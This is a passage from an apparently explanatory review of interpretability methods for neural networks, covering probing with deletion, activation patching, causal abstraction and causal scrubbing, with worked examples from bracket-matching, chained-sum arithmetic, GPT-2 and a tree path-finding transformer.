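| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

A probe can read both parts of speech and phrase starts from the model, but the model seems to use only the former when it predicts words. This finding applies only to the final prediction step. When the word was hidden, deleting information about phrase starts earlier in the model had a small effect around layers 5 and 7.

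The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because either deletion destroys almost everything. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the deleted labels back and retrained the part after the deletion. Word accuracy recovered to 97% for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other information.

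Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the probe's directions for two of three properties. One of the methods they recommend deletes a single direction per class, calculated from the class averages. For grammatical relations, this method deleted 41 directions instead of 779. Word accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 94% after deleting 41 random directions, which is much clearer evidence that the model uses the information.

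### Depth, distance and the matching bracket

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) applied deletion to a synthetic task in which transformers completed sequences with 20 to 40 types of bracket. Each closing bracket had to match the latest opening bracket that was still open, as in `([{}])`. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and most had a 64-dimensional residual stream. When a closing bracket came at least ten positions after its partner, they got it right at least 98% of the time.

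A probe read the type of the matching bracket with 100% accuracy, and the head in the second layer put about 98% of its attention on that bracket. The predicted nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. For the distance between pairs of brackets in the nesting tree, the correlation was only 0.35, and the probe's errors were larger than if it had always predicted the average. This is weak evidence for Sharma and colleagues' claim that distance is decodable.

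They then intervened on each quantity:

| Intervention | Change in long-distance accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delete the depth direction | 0 |
| Delete 2 distance directions | 0 |
| Delete 8 distance directions | −0.015 |
| Delete 2 random directions | −0.197 |
| Delete 8 random directions | −0.485 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 |
| Block attention to a random position | −0.014 |

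With attention to the matching bracket blocked, accuracy was 4.6% for 20 bracket types, 3.3% for 30 and 2.2% to 2.7% for 40. That is about what guessing the type would give, so nothing else in the networks made up for the loss. Blocking a random position is a weak control, because the head gives the other positions almost no attention anyway, but this result doesn't depend on that comparison.

The evidence that the model doesn't use depth and distance is weaker. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the second layer, after all the attention has finished. If they made the deletions there too, they tested only whether the last matrix needs depth or distance to produce the next bracket. In a more relevant test, reported in an appendix, they removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys that determine the second layer's attention. Attention to the matching bracket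 fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 directions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. So the directions that seemed useless in the main test probably help the head find the right bracket. Depth would be useful for this, since the bracket to close is always the latest opening bracket at the current depth. Sharma and colleagues don't report a control that removes random directions in this test, so some of the drop may not be specific to the probe's directions.

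It is also odd that deleting 2 random directions out of 64 lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while deleting the probe's 2 directions didn't lower it at all. A random direction overlaps slightly with everything in the stream, including the bracket type, whereas activations may hardly vary along the distance directions from one input to the next. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that a probe can yield a direction with less variance than a random one, which makes the effect of deleting it uninterpretable. Measuring how much each deletion changed the activations would show whether this happened here. Deleting 16 and 32 distance directions did lower accuracy, by 32 and 46 percentage points on average, but the spread was as large as the average, presumably because accuracy fell sharply in some runs and hardly at all in others.

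Sharma and colleagues also deleted the matching bracket's type from the residual stream, which did far less damage than blocking attention. They conclude that the network uses the type in its attention pattern rather than in the stream. But attention can affect the answer only by writing to the stream, and the network can't produce the right closing bracket unless the stream contains the type. The deletion must therefore have missed at least part of the type information the network was using.

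In a follow-up, Sharma and colleagues tested four networks on matching a verb to its subject in simple made-up sentences. When they blocked the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject, accuracy fell to chance in three of the networks. The fourth also used this attention in its first layer, and failed only when they blocked it in both layers.

### Counting shapes in pictures

A network can also depend on activations from which a probe can extract little information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and takes its answer from an extra token called CLS.

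Huang and Chang ran a model on a picture with a square and a rectangle, and on another with only the same square. They then copied the square's activation from the first run into the second. Doing this in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, although a probe predicted the count poorly from shape patches in those layers. In the last layers, the probe's accuracy was above 90%, but copying the activation no longer changed the answer.

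A probe could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. When the token was copied earlier, later layers could still overwrite the copied count with information from the shapes.

The shape patches may carry only a rough signal that other shapes are present. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activation from a picture with three shapes into a run with the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. The probes may also have done badly because they had only 750 training pictures for vectors of 768 numbers.

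### When deletion misses the value

Deleting one direction often doesn't delete the value. *Refit the Probe* reports that in a small transformer trained on bracket sequences, probe accuracy was 100% before the deletion and 100% for a new probe fitted afterwards. More thorough deletion reversed the conclusion that the readable information didn't matter. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3% when random directions were deleted. Researchers should therefore refit the probe after every deletion. If the new probe can still read the value, an unchanged answer is very weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

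Even if a refitted linear probe fails, the information may still be there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that nonlinear classifiers can recover information after linear deletion. A transformer's MLP blocks are also nonlinear, so they might still use that information.

Some networks don't give each value its own directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine tokens. In the two smallest, replacing the directions that supposedly held a token never produced the intended output. These networks stored every token in the same dimensions but at a different scale for each position, and an intervention based on this worked 83% to 87% of the time. Larger networks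 used separate directions.

To handle duplicate copies of the same information in an activation, Tucker and colleagues hide a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, so that the probe learns to use every copy. With these probes, they found signs that a BERT model trained to answer questions uses sentence structure, where ordinary probes had found none.

### When deletion damages something else

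A drop in accuracy can also be misleading, because deleting one feature can damage another. Suppose a network answers yes whenever the first number in its activation is positive, and never uses the second. If the two numbers are correlated, a probe for the second might learn the direction (1, 1). Deleting that direction turns the activation (1, 3) into (−1, 1), which flips the answer from yes to no. Kumar and colleagues prove that iterative deletion can mix features in this way and may eventually destroy all the information the task needs. In a synthetic task, the researcher can reduce the risk by drawing the values independently.

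Deletion can also produce activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the loss of information from what they call spoofing, where the replacement gives later layers false information. To minimize spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. On a task where GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name, this did 11% as much damage for the median component as replacing the output with zero, so most of the damage from zeroing didn't come from missing information.

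Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that unnatural activations can produce the expected answer through pathways the network doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to test whether researchers could detect them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of how unnatural activations are performed worse than chance. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen's own detector flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions, so the problem may be uncommon there.

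### Combining the two results

If a probe can't read a value, the researcher has no direction to delete. The model may still be using the value, because a linear probe can miss one stored in another form, though Elazar and colleagues infer that the model can't be using it. To test this without a direction, the researcher can replace the whole activation or block attention to its position, as in the lower row of the table.

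| | The answer changes more than in the control | The answer changes no more than in the control |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe reads the value** | The network probably uses the value or something correlated with it. Independent values and a mild replacement make this more convincing. | The value is present, but there's no evidence of use at this point. Non-use is plausible only if new probes, including nonlinear ones, can't read it after the deletion. |
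| **Probe doesn't read the value** | The network uses something here. It may be the value in a form the probe missed, part of the value, or something else. | There's no evidence of the value here. The network may hold it at another position or layer, keep a backup, or solve the task without it. |

Deleting a value shows at most that the answer depends on it, not how the network uses it. Activation patching is a stricter test because researchers can predict the specific new answer it should produce.

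## Patching activations to find where intermediate results act

If a network solves `a=3+4,b=a+5,b=?` by computing that a is 7, changing that internal 7 to a 9 should change the answer from 12 to 14. Activation patching makes this change by copying a vector from a run on another problem, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the network represents a 7 or a 9.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure much like this one:

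1. Choose two inputs of the same length that differ in one value. Here the clean input contains `a=3+4` and the other contains `a=3+6`. Researchers call the second input corrupted, although there is nothing wrong with it.
2. Run the network on the corrupted input and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the clean input, but overwrite the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. The later layers then continue as usual.
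4. Compare the output with that of an ordinary clean run.
5. Repeat this for every layer and position, and average over many pairs of inputs.

Suppose a two-layer network computes the 7 at the first comma in layer 1 and uses it at the question mark in layer 2. Patching the residual stream would then give these answers:

| Where the patch goes in | At the 4 | At the first comma | At the question mark |
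|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| After layer 1 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| After layer 2 | 12 | 12 | 14 |

Only the middle row is informative, because the two runs differ only at the 4 before layer 1, and the output depends only on the final position after the last layer. If the network instead added all three numbers at the question mark in layer 2, the patch after layer 1 would still work at the 4 and would have no effect at the comma.

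A 2023 tutorial, *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, works through such a grid for the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", which a model should continue with "Hart". In a two-layer model, information about the first "Alex" moved to the position of "Hart" in the first layer and to the end of the prompt in the second, as in an induction head. In GPT-2 Small, the same movement happened across several layers.

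In the tutorial, patching from a prompt with "Alex Carroll" supplied a new value, and the model answered "Carroll". Patching from a prompt with "Sarah Hart" only removed information, leaving the model with no clear preference between the surnames because nothing in the prompt then linked "Alex" to either one.

### Measuring the change

Most patches change the answer only partly, so researchers need a graded measure. The usual one is the logit difference, here the logit for 12 minus the logit for 14. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For a corrupted activation inserted into a clean run, the scaled effect is

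$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

For example:

| Run | Logit for 12 | Logit for 14 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Patched | 5 | 7 | −2 |

The effect is (6 + 2) / (6 + 6) = 0.67. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it did as much as changing the whole input. Values can fall outside this range.

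Accuracy would miss many partial effects. A patch that lowers the logit difference from 6 to 1 still leaves 12 ahead of 14, so accuracy doesn't change. Probability would capture partial effects, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that favours all numbers over letters.

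The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose a patch into the corrupted run only does damage, and both logits end up at 0. The logit difference rises from −6 to 0, which looks like half of a full recovery, even though the logit for 12 has fallen. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual logits too. With arithmetic modulo 23, a researcher can check all 23 to see whether the predicted number has the highest logit.

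### Restoring and corrupting

Patching can also insert a clean activation into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call the procedure above noising. Denoising tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer, while noising tests whether that activation is necessary to keep the answer.

The two tests can disagree when the answer depends on more than one thing. Suppose the corrupted problem is `a=3+6,b=a+1,b=?`, which differs from the clean one in two numbers. Restoring the 7 at the first comma gives 7+1=8, so the 7 isn't sufficient for the answer 12. Inserting the 9 into the clean run gives 9+5=14, so the 7 is necessary.

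The opposite happens when either of two intermediate results is enough to produce the answer. A network that checks brackets might answer "no" if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at any point in the string, or if the totals differ. The string `()))` fails both checks, and `(())` passes both. Noising the run on `()))` by inserting the "passed" result of one check leaves the other check failing, so the answer stays "no" and neither result looks necessary. A researcher who used only noising would therefore miss both results, although restoring either "failed" result in the run on `(())` is enough to produce a "no".

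It is also easy to read too much into sufficiency. Restoring the vector at the first comma after layer 1 may bring back the 12, but only because that vector contains the results of all earlier computation in the clean run, including the output of a head in layer 1.

Patching in either direction misses components that do the same thing for both inputs. If 3+4 becomes 3+6, patching won't find the head that fetches a 5 present in both. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with different changes to the input. To test whether a particular later component uses a value, they can use a variant called path patching, which lets the patch reach only that component.

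### Changing the numbers but not the result

If patching in the first comma's vector from the run with 3+6 changes the answer to 14, that vector may contain the sum, 9. But the answer would also be 14 if the vector contained only the 6 and a later head fetched the 3 from the 3's position.

To tell these apart, the researcher can patch from a run with 2+5, which changes both numbers but keeps a equal to 7. If later layers take only the value of a from the comma, the patch should not change the model's output.

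| What later layers take from the comma | Answer after patching from 3+6 | Answer after patching from 2+5 |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a | 14 | 12 |
| Only the second number | 14 | 13 |
| Both numbers, not yet added | 14 | 12 |
| Nothing | 12 | 12 |

The last row shows why both patches are needed. An unchanged answer after the patch from 2+5 means little unless the patch from 3+6 has an effect at the same place.

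The first and third rows are harder to separate. If the vector at the comma stores the two numbers separately and a later layer adds them, the patch copies in both 2 and 5, which still add up to 7, so replacing the whole vector can't distinguish this case from a finished sum. The control shows that the vector contains everything the later layers need about a, but not that the addition has already happened. To test whether it has, a researcher could compare a probe's accuracy on the activations with its accuracy on plain copies of the two numbers, as Shalev Merin did.

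The control also needs a different measure, because both problems have the answer 12 and there is no second answer to compare it with. Lin and colleagues used the relative drop in the logit for the correct answer $r$:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{logit}_{\text{clean}}(r) - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{patched}}(r)}{\mathrm{logit}_{\text{clean}}(r)}.$$

This ratio depends on an arbitrary baseline. If a logit drops from 10 to 8, the effect is 0.2. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the network's predictions, but the drop is then from 20 to 18 and the effect is 0.1. Subtracting the average of all the logits first would fix this. Lin and colleagues found that the two measures gave much the same results where both apply.

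### Chained sums with the equations in order

Lin and colleagues applied both kinds of patch to their network trained on ordered equations, the one that also solved most seven-step problems.

They first changed a single number and patched the residual stream, averaging the effects over 100 problems. Replacing one vector at a time had little effect, so they replaced blocks of four, covering two neighbouring layers and two neighbouring tokens. The effects were concentrated at the end of each equation and appeared in deeper layers for later equations, forming a diagonal line across the grid of layers and tokens. One would expect this pattern if the network finishes each equation at its end and uses the result in the next equation a few layers later.

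Block patches locate an effect less precisely than they seem to. When Zhang and Nanda patched several MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, the highest effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first. Lin and colleagues did this, and they found a similar diagonal with blocks of other sizes.

Next came the control with a fixed intermediate value. In `a=4+6,d=a+5,c=1+d`, the value of d is 15. Lin and colleagues patched from two kinds of problem:

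| First two equations of the other problem | a | d |
|---|---|---|
| `a=4+1,d=a+10` | 5 | 15 |
| `a=4+1,d=a+4` | 5 | 9 |

Both problems change a, so patches from either should matter in the first two equations. Once the network has computed d, only the patch from the second problem should matter. As expected, the effect continued into the third equation when d changed, and shrank between the second and third equations when d stayed at 15. It shrank at the place where the diagonal had shown information moving on. The vectors there may still hold 10 and 5 instead of 15, for the reason given above, but the network evidently gets the information about d that it needs for the next equation from them.

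Lin and colleagues also patched the attention and MLP outputs separately. Attention mattered most in the middle layers, and the MLP blocks in the first and last layers. They suggest that attention carries the intermediate results forward while the MLP blocks strengthen the representations of the inputs and the answer. Their explanation does not establish which part of the network does the arithmetic.

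Lin and colleagues also ran a test without patching, in which they limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation takes six tokens, including its comma. If a token can attend only to itself and the five before it, the window at the end of one equation stops one token short of the end of the previous equation. With this limit, the network could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly when they widened the window to include the previous equation's result.

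Even with the narrow window, information could have moved back to front in short hops of up to five tokens per layer, but the network had evidently not learned to pass results that way. The network also wasn't using a single head at the question mark to read every number directly. That would require a window of about 30 tokens for a five-step problem, and a much narrower window was enough for the recovery.

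### Shuffled equations and the shortcut

The network that Lin and colleagues trained on shuffled equations did worse when more equations subtracted a variable, as `b=5-a` does. The drop was already steep on three-step problems, as these results for test equations in order show:

| Steps | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | | |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | |
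| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

If the network took the shortcut of adding the numbers with their written signs, it would be right only by luck once an equation subtracted a variable. Modulo 23, a lucky answer comes up about once in 23 problems, or 4% of the time. The network's 3% to 5% accuracy on long problems with several subtracted variables matches that rate. Its 83% accuracy on three-step problems with one subtracted variable is far too high for the shortcut, so it must have had some way of handling a reversed sign in short chains.

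Patching supports the idea that such networks combine the numbers directly. Lin and colleagues patched a 24-layer network that started from GPT-2's pretrained weights, because the networks trained from scratch were too inaccurate. In equations such as `b=a+5`, `b=5+a` and `b=a-5`, patching changed the answer only at the numbers and the final positions, not at the letter *a*. In `b=5-a`, patching the letter did change the answer, so the network used something it had stored about the variable in that case.

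Adding the numbers directly is correct as long as no variable is subtracted, and this network switched to using the variable when it was subtracted. Direct addition therefore isn't quite a shortcut in the sense of a method that fails on new inputs. The network seems to have had two methods and to have become unreliable when it had to use the second one several times in a row.

More data also reduced the failures. With the 24-layer network and five-step problems in shuffled order, accuracy changed as follows:

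| Training templates | Three variables subtracted | Four variables subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 per length | 35% | 8% |
| 50,000 per length | 70% | 26% |
| The same, but 500,000 for five steps | 81% | 44% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw. The network is unreliable at 44%, but that is far above the 4% the shortcut would give, and the network was still improving.

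The title of their study, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, therefore claims more than the results support. Their first network took the arithmetic steps that the study was looking for, passing results from one equation to the next, even in longer chains than it had seen in training. They have a reason to count even this as a fixed pattern. When the equations are in order, each one uses the result just before it, so the network never has to look up a variable by name and might fail if it had to. A fairer summary would be that the order of the equations in the training data strongly affected whether the network learned to take the arithmetic steps.

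### When other layers compensate

Patching an important component can have little effect on the output, because later layers may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 prompts about facts and a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when outputs from other prompts replace the layer's output and later layers run on the changed input. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

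In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the top answer's logit. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered that logit, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was near the middle of the network, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Replacing a layer there that added 2 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.6.

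The researcher can check for this by measuring both the direct and total effects. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, the researcher can compare each later layer's contribution with and without the patch, or hold the later layers at their clean values during the patched run so that the patch can't change them.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-2 Small while studying how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they disabled the "name mover" heads that copy the right name, backup heads took over. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with damage. But McGrath and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model trained without dropout.

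Layers can also counteract each other in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer just wrote. The effect was absent at the start of training and grew during pretraining. When they changed how much one layer wrote, the next layer's correction changed to match. In these models, a patch to a single layer's output may therefore appear to have a weaker effect than it would without the next layer's correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this behavior, which is weak evidence that small networks with the same design also lack it.

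Compensation is a particular problem for the fixed-value control because researchers hope to see no effect, and later layers could also produce that result by repairing the change. The best protection is the matching patch that changes the intermediate value. If that patch has a clear effect at the same layer and position, later layers aren't simply repairing every change made there.

### When the result depends on the setup

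The choice of corrupted input can change which parts of a network look important. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the vectors of the key words with swapping those words for similar ones, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping produced hardly any. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

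Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network instead of just removing information. On the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers normally gave 58% of their attention to the right name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the name movers split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the name movers then brought back only 49% of the logit difference. When they swapped the name instead of adding noise, restoring the same heads brought back all of the difference.

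The results also depend on which word changes. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name movers when they altered only the second "John", but almost every method detected all three when they altered the first "John" and "Mary".

The choice of measure can also cause patching to miss components. GPT-2 has harmful heads, which lower the logit of the right name. Swapping the second "John" had already reduced the probability of the right name to 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Patching detected both harmful heads when the effect was measured by logit difference, but only one when it was measured by probability.

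Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words where possible, measuring the effect with the logit difference, and trying the swap at several positions. Synthetic tasks make this easier because a generator can produce any number of matched pairs. In a chained sum, a researcher can change the first number, the second number or the sign, and check whether patching identifies the same comma each time.

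### When a patch opens an unused pathway

A vector usually contains more than one value, so researchers sometimes replace only the part of it that lies along one direction. For a direction $v$ of length one, the patched vector is

$$h' = h + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h)\,v.$$

Researchers can find the direction that encodes an intermediate result by training it so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction found this way can produce the right change through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

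Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. It takes a number $x$, computes $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which is $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Patching the vector for the input 1, (1, 0, 1), from the vector for 5, (5, 0, 5), along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2+1=5. The network behaves as if the input were 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. This happens because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit.

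Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first and measured how much a patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Direction in the layer 8 MLP block | Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 |
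|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the three results were similar. For the MLP block, replacing a single direction had a large effect, but replacing the whole vector did not shift the output the expected way. An effective direction could be found even when the MLP block had random weights.

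If a direction seems to hold the value of a, the researcher should check this by replacing the whole vector, removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later components, and repeating the search in a network with random weights. Makelov and colleagues also consider the residual stream safer to patch than an MLP block, because everything written earlier at that position has to pass through it.

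Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed a method for finding such directions, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the second check can reject a good explanation. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit, the obvious choice, changes the output from 1 to 5. When they removed the part of this direction that does not affect the output, patching raised the output only to 1.8, or 20% of the full effect. They argue that what Makelov and colleagues call an illusion is an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations.

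The 20% figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code did rescale it, and they expect this to make the result worse. But with rescaling, the patched vector is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2·1.6+1.8=5, so the third unit passes the check. The misleading direction then passes too, because the output responds to only one direction and both patches reduce to it. The three-unit network is therefore too small to show whether the check works.

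Wu and colleagues also object that in GPT-2, the patch along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component among several can matter without changing the answer alone. In practice the two sides agree, since neither would conclude that GPT-2 stores the order of the names along that direction. The strongest evidence against that conclusion is that replacing the whole MLP vector didn't have the expected effect, and Wu and colleagues' argument about the three-unit network doesn't address this result.

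### Patching two places at once

Patching one place at a time leaves another question open. If changing a component raises the logit difference by 0.5, would it still do so after a change elsewhere in the network? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that single patches generally can't answer this, and they propose a test that uses four runs. If $Y(u,v)$ is the output with replacement $u$ at an earlier component and $v$ at a later one, and 0 stands for a component's clean output, they compute

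$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

If the later component's effect is the same whether or not the earlier one has changed, $T$ is 0. In GPT-2 Small, $T$ was measured for the name movers together with the earlier heads that guide them. It was typically 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, though it was much larger for some combinations. A repeat on 24 new prompts also gave small values. Because the name mover's output was fixed in each run, the test shows that the two outputs combine almost additively, but not how the earlier heads influence the name mover's output.

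For chained sums, the logit difference is the wrong output to use in this test because it can give a nonzero $T$ even when the network adds perfectly. Suppose one patch changes the 7 at the first comma to a 9 and another changes the 5 to an 8. The correct answer is 12 with no patch, 14 with the first, 15 with the second and 17 with both, so $T$ calculated from the answers is 17−14−15+12=0. But the difference between the logits for 12 and 14 might be 6 in the clean run, −6 with the first patch, and about 0 with the second patch or both, where neither 12 nor 14 is the answer. $T$ calculated from these differences is about 12.

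A better test is to predict the answer itself. With both patches, the network should answer 17, although the runs that supplied the 9 and the 8 produced the answers 14 and 15. To get 17, a later layer must add two values that never occurred together in any original run. Causal scrubbing applies the same idea to every activation that a hypothesis covers.

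## Testing a complete account of the algorithm

Patching can show that the answer to `a=3+4,b=a+5,b=?` depends on the vector at the first comma, but a complete account of the algorithm also states which values the network computes, where it stores each one, and which later component uses it. Such an account predicts the results of many different swaps, so researchers can test it as a whole.

### Comparing a network with a causal model

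A causal model is a small program made of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The causal model first computes S = x + y, then S + z. The hypothesis pairs S with a location L in the network, such as the residual stream at one position after one layer.

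An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the causal model and in the network. For the input (1, 2, 3), both output 6. If S is taken from the input (4, 5, 6) instead, the causal model outputs 9+3=12. The matching swap in the network is an activation patch, which copies the activation at L from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12. If L supplied only the second digit, the network would output 1+5+3=9, and if later layers ignored L, it would still output 6.

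Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs to test. A trained network may match the causal model on only some of them, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later work on the theory, uses interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree.

Geiger and colleagues used the method on two networks that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT model with 88% accuracy partly matched a causal model that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A recurrent network with 46% accuracy didn't match it at all.

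They argue that a perfect match would show that L encodes x+y. But these swaps, like other patches of a whole vector, can't show whether L holds the finished sum or the two digits side by side, to be added later.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis with swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a network takes a list of three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results, while component C and the third number don't matter.

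When the input is (5, 6, 7), a researcher can then replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's output can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements in the same run. It starts at the output and works backwards, choosing a new random input for each component from those that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

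The usual score compares losses. The loss on one prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right token. The share of performance recovered is

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. With 35 possible tokens, that is $\ln 35 = 3.56$. If the original network has a loss of 0.05, the scores work out like this:

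| Behaviour after scrubbing | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original network | 0.05 | 100% |
| Slightly worse | 0.40 | 90% |
| Guesses between two tokens, one of them right | 0.69 | 82% |
| Gives all 35 tokens the same probability | 3.56 | 0% |
| Gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 40,000 | 10.57 | −200% |

Here, a score as high as 82% means that the network is only picking at random between two answers. As with accuracy, a researcher needs to know what a simple method would score.

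The score also depends on how much the hypothesis specifies. If it says only that the whole network computes the answer, it permits no swaps inside the network and recovers 100%. Redwood Research saw scores fall as hypotheses became more detailed. In a small transformer that checked whether brackets balanced, three attention heads seemed to do the work. Two of them tested whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and began with an opening one, and the third tested the nesting depth. Adding an account of how the first two got their information gave a score of 88%, and adding one for the third instead gave 84%. With both, the score was 72%. (The baseline here was the loss with shuffled labels, so these figures aren't directly comparable with scores from the formula above.)

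The usual two-head explanation of induction did worse, recovering only 35% of a two-layer language model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. A revised explanation recovered 86% by letting the later head compare three consecutive tokens and adding several other routes for information.

In a comment some months later, one of the method's authors admitted they did not know what such percentages mean. A score of 50% might mean that an explanation is mostly right but lacks some details, or that it is basically wrong. The author proposed checking explanations by what they let people do, such as construct inputs that fool the network. Another commenter had tested published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic and found that the explanations held up quite well.

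A wrong hypothesis can still get a good score. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one the network uses. Scrubbing also requires inputs that agree exactly on the chosen value. Ordinary text may not contain any, but a generator of synthetic problems can produce them.

### A transformer that finds paths in trees

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues combined probing, patching and scrubbing to explain one network. Each problem was a tree of 16 nodes in which every node had at most two children. The prompt listed the 15 edges, then a goal and the root. The goal was always a leaf (a node with no children). The network had to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass.

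The network had six layers with one attention head each, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 1.2 million parameters. It was trained on 150,000 trees with their edges in shuffled order. On 15,000 new trees, it produced the whole path correctly 99.7% of the time. More than 10¹⁷ trees are possible, so it can't have stored the answers.

Here is one of the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues print, with its edges rearranged so that the lowest come first:

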